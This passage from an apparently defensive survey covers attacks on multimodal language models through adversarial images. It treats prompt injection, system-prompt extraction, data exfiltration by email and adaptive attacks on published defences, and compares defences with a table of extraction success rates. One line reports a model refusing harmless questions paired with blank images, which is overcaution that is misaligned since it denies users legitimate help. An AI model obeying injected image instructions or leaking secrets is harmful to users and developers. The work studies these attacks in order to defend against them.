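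*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, states that certificates apply most naturally to encoders and mostly don't cover attacks on instruction-following. Seferis and colleagues certify the whole model, but only for a yes-or-no property of its answer. To rule out injected links, a developer would need another judge that checks for links, and the certificate would still hold only within the same small radius.

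### Training on refusals and instructions

Robust encoders and certificates don't stop legible instructions in an image, because a good encoder is supposed to pass the words on. The language model has to learn when to ignore them. In safety training, developers can include pictures containing written harmful requests and reward the model for refusing. They can also train the model to rank its sources of instructions by giving it documents and pictures with instructions that contradict the developer or user, and rewarding it for ignoring those instructions.

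Results from commercial models give only indirect evidence of how well this works. Claude 4.5 resisted Ding and colleagues' covert injections far better than GPT-5 did, but its training may not be the reason. In *Repeat-After-Me*, pictures usually got GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to reveal private facts that the developer had told them to keep secret, so their training did not reliably make them put the developer's instruction above the picture.

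Such training can also make a model too cautious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused far more harmless questions when they came with a blank image, though the cause is unknown.

### Protecting the system prompt

The surest way to protect a password or access key is to leave it out of the system prompt. For the rest of the prompt, Das and colleagues tested three defences against their typed extraction requests. The first adds an instruction not to reveal the prompt. The second, called a sandwich defence, puts such instructions before and after the prompt. The third is a filter outside the model that substitutes a refusal for any answer containing the whole prompt or a long enough run of words from it.

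The table shows the highest success rate that any of their three requests reached on any of their three collections of prompts.

| Model | No defence | Added instruction | Sandwich | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 99.0% | 16.5% | 5.0% | 32.3% |
| Falcon-3 | 95.2% | 78.7% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Gemma-2 | 89.4% | 74.5% | 68.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4 | 99.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

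The instructions work only if the model follows them, and Gemma-2 often didn't. The figures for the single added instruction also need checking, because for every model and collection they are identical to two decimal places across the three requests. That is unlikely unless the researchers reused one measurement.

The filter examines only the answer, so it doesn't rely on the model to refuse and would work the same way if the request came from a picture. But the test favoured the filter, because Das and colleagues' requests asked for the exact text, which is what the filter looks for, and they did not adapt the requests to the defence. They cite earlier work that extracted prompts through translation, and a translated prompt would share few long runs of words with the original. Fairoze and colleagues extracted secret digits by having the model encode them, which would also evade this kind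 of filter.

GPT-4's near-zero rates may likewise be weak evidence about images, because they come from a few fixed typed requests for whole prompts, while *Repeat-After-Me* used pictures to try to extract single facts. A developer still can't assume that an instruction that stops typed requests will also work against pictures.

### Closing the exits

Even if an adversarial image works perfectly, a third party cannot obtain the private text unless the application has a way to send it out. OpenAI's check on web addresses blocks one such route.

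An application can restrict tools in a similar way. If it sends email only to addresses the user has already approved, it will discard the command in Bailey and colleagues' email attack, even if the model writes that command perfectly. Ordinary software enforces the rule, so an adversarial image can't weaken it. The drawback is that the assistant can't email a new contact until the user approves the address.

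Asking the user to confirm each new recipient restores that ability. The confirmation should show the full content of the message, since models can put private data into a tool's input without repeating it in the visible reply. Confirmations should also be rare enough that people read them, since someone who approves 50 harmless requests a day may approve a harmful one too.

Developers can also keep untrusted content away from the part of the system that acts. For example, one model with no tools or private data reads an image of an invoice and returns only the supplier, amount and due date. Software checks that each field has the right form, and a second model, which doesn't receive the image, prepares the payment. An attack image could still falsify the amount, but it couldn't add a command to forward the user's email. This design is hard to apply to an agent that operates a computer from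 screenshots, because the screenshots have to determine where the agent clicks next. It could instead visit unfamiliar pages in a session with no access to email or earlier conversations, which leaves less to steal.

None of this stops an attacking user, who can read a harmful answer or a leaked system prompt on the screen. It also doesn't stop a third party who wants to mislead the user, for example with a stock recommendation, because that attack is complete once the user reads the answer.

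### Slowing down architecture probes

Hu and colleagues, who recovered patch sizes from pictures of grids, suggest hiding the pattern by randomly varying the preprocessing or by dividing the picture with convolutional layers. They also suggest controls on queries that look like probing, but they didn't test any of these measures.

By a rough calculation, random resizing might make the drop in accuracy shallower. If the system changed the scale of each picture by up to 5%, cells 28 pixels wide would reach an encoder with 14-pixel patches at widths between 26.6 and 29.4 pixels, and only some of them would line up with the patches. An attacker could compensate with more queries, using about four times as many pictures to detect a drop half as deep with the same confidence. Random resizing would also make it harder for the model to give exact coordinates, which computer-using agents need.

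Query limits make the attack harder still. The smaller version needs 200 pictures for each of 40 cell sizes, or 8,000 queries. With a limit of 100 queries a day, that would take 80 days from one account, but an attacker with 80 accounts could finish in a day. Since OpenAI and Anthropic already publish much of their resizing rules, protecting the rest may not justify much inconvenience to customers.

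### Adaptive attackers and repeated attempts

Attackers who adapt to a defence have defeated many published ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports this for defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A convincing evaluation therefore has to include an attacker who knows the defence and optimises against it. Bailey and colleagues describe a common error in which a defence only disrupts the gradients that the test attack uses. An attack that gets around the disruption succeeds with the same pixel budget.

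A model can also look more robust than it is simply because the attack ran for too few optimisation steps. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 steps for their forced strings because 500 steps succeeded much less often. A shorter attack would have made even an undefended model look fairly robust.

Success rates per attempt also understate the danger from a persistent attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

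1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 4/255, 2% of the attacks succeeded against the weaker FARE encoder. At that rate, an attacker would have an 18% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, 64% in 50 and 87% in 100. None of the 150 attacks on the stronger encoder succeeded, but that result is statistically consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

Treating the attempts as independent is a strong assumption. The weaker encoder's three failures involved only two of the six target strings, and the string telling the user to sell their stocks accounted for two of them. Repeated attempts with one of the other four strings might never work. However, an attacker who has tested the pictures privately may need only one public attempt.

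When an attacker plants an image on a popular page, each visit by an assistant is another attempt. If the average success rate is 2%, the expected number of successful attacks in 10,000 visits is 200, whether or not the outcomes are independent.
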